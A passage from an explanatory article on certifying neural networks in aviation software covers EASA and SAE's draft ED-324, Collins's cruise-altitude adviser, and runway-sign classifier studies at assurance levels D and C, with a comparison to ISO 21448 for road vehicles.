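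The draft uses EASA's W-shaped process and the idea of learning assurance. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", a single unit for assurance made up of one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. DO-178C would still apply to the software that implements the unit.

The first edition will cover only supervised-learning models that do not adapt in service, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee. Developers may not use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above DAL C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

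That limit is close to the point where testing alone becomes impractical. By the rule of three, 1,000 copies of a system could demonstrate the failure rate allowed at level C in under two weeks, but would need more than three years for level B. The committee's stated reason for caution, however, is to keep the uncertainties of a new technology away from the most serious risks.

The first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027.

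EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its own rules, and the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished network. Regulators have long accepted evidence about process for ordinary software, but that process includes people reading the code and tracing it to requirements. Without that step, a record of careful development is weaker evidence about the product.

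The committee's presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer who took this literally could treat unintended behaviour as a matter of accuracy and overlook how much harm the remaining errors could do.

### An adviser on cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace took one of the first networks through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate that altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

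The company chose a function with little effect on safety. The network only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at DAL D. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence to require without exposing flights to much risk.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper in three parts. The first part described the network's design and ODD. The second described the training data and explained how Collins had collected them and trained the network. The third gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA made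 no allowance for the network being only one component of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, conclude from this that developers can certify new machine-learning functions under existing processes. The case supports that conclusion for functions of this kind, but this network doesn't pose the hardest problems. The developer can use the original algorithm to compute the right answer for as many test inputs as needed, which isn't possible when the task is finding a runway in an image. At level D, DO-178C also requires no structural coverage, so Collins did not need a substitute for it.

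### Reading runway signs

Two studies examine a function that does depend on images. Konstantin Dmitriev of the Technical University of Munich, Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center and their colleagues designed a hypothetical system that uses a camera to read airport signs while an aircraft taxies, and considered three versions of it.

| Version | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads each sign aloud to the pilot | D |
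| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot at signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | C |
| Autonomous | Helps to steer an aircraft that taxies itself | A or B |

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a prototype they built of the network for the first version. They generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator, kept 500 and used 30 per cent of those for testing. They also took about 50 real images from online videos filmed in cockpits. The network had to find at least 95 per cent of the signs.

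At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The team traced most of the failures to too few training images for some conditions and wrongly placed boxes around signs in the simulated data. After they corrected these problems, the network found more than 99 per cent of the signs in the combined test set.

Dmitriev and colleagues then go through the DO-178C objectives for development and verification at level D. Their main step is to treat the training data as part of the requirements. Reviewers can then check the images for accuracy and consistency, as they would written requirements, and check that each requirement has at least one test image. They conclude that a developer can meet every level D objective in this way.

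The study acknowledges that its tests are modest. The normal test set contained about 150 simulated images. Even a perfect score on these and the 50 real images would show only that the network misses fewer than about 1.5 per cent of signs, if the images were independent. The team also retested after correcting the data, a practice that EASA warns may invalidate a test set.

The study measures success by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs present, so a network that found every sign and also reported many that did not exist would still score 100 per cent. The separate robustness tests partly address this problem, since they include images of other objects with writing on them, in which the network should find nothing. But those tests cover only the distractions that the team thought of.

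### Two networks for level C

Level C adds objectives that a network cannot easily meet, including structural coverage and the verification of low-level requirements. In the second study, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues work around these objectives by running two different networks at once. They argue that if each network checks the other, each needs to reach only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

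The developers made the two networks as different as they could. One is a compact 19-layer design, and the other has 50 layers and first proposes possible locations, then examines them. Different people built them with different programming tools. The training images came from two flight simulators, and the requirements also call for different hardware.

A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two results. It blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes around it do not overlap enough. It measures the overlap as

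IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box).

Suppose each box is 40 pixels wide and 15 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other. They share 300 of the 900 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.33. The monitor accepts anything above 0.32, so it would accept this result.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 as the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. That choice does not depend on how often both networks are wrong at once, which is what matters for safety. If both misread a sign in the same way, or both miss it, they agree and the monitor does not detect the error.

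Because the two networks have different designs and images, they should err together less often than the 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. But they share one list of data requirements, which covers three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position. A condition missing from that list, such as a sign half hidden by a parked vehicle, could be missing from both sets of images.

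EASA might also reject the reduction from level C to level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not think a network qualifies for a lower level simply because it is part of a larger system. Redundancy is a stronger reason, but only if someone can show that the networks rarely fail together.

The study's treatment of data is easier to apply elsewhere. The team tagged each image with the requirements it meets, such as fog or dusk, and used a program to count the images for each requirement. This restores some traceability, though it links requirements to images rather than to weights. A requirement with no images is easy to see in a chart of the counts, as line 5 of the horn program was in the coverage log. The listed conditions can combine in 1,296 ways, too many for the 500 images in the first network's dataset to cover. But they form only 166 pairs, so the test of pairs that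 EASA asks for is feasible.

### Whether the existing processes are enough

The Collins project and the level D study give some support to the view that aviation's existing processes can handle neural networks if developers apply them properly. On this view, training data are a new form of requirement, a trained network is a new form of design, and engineers already know how to review requirements and test designs. The FAA prefers existing methods out of similar confidence, and using them lets developers start now instead of waiting for a standard.

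In its 2021 statement of concerns, the joint committee concludes that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own, because nobody can trace the low-level design that training produces back to the intended functions. It lists unintended behaviour among the things that conventional checks are less able to predict and detect.

Network A shows what goes wrong when examples serve as requirements. A reviewer who treated its three training examples as the requirements would have to pass it. Reviewing data as requirements can catch wrong labels and visible gaps, but a finite set of examples still does not determine the behaviour between them.

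The success at level D also proves less than it seems to. DO-178C requires little evidence at that level that software does nothing beyond its requirements, because a failure would do little harm. Such evidence is difficult to produce for neural networks, and the existing process works for a level D network largely because it requires so little of it. From level C upwards the standard requires more, and Dmitriev and colleagues themselves looked for alternatives at that point.

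### Unknown scenarios on the road

For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system as designed cannot cope with a situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A white truck against a bright sky might be an unknown hazardous scenario until a camera fails to recognise one and the developers find out. They can then change the system or restrict where it operates.

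Under the standard, developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, then argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components, including networks whose outputs are not good enough even though the software runs correctly.

In aviation, Dmitriev and colleagues discuss scenario-based testing, taken from an earlier version of ISO 21448, as a supplement to conventional tests for systems with very many possible inputs. They were still evaluating this method when they published the level D study.

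DO-178C requires confidence that software has no unintended functions, while ISO 21448 allows for some hazardous scenarios remaining undiscovered but requires an estimate of the risk they carry. The second requirement suits neural networks better, since nobody can examine their code for unwanted functions. But the estimate must still cover conditions that the tests never sampled.
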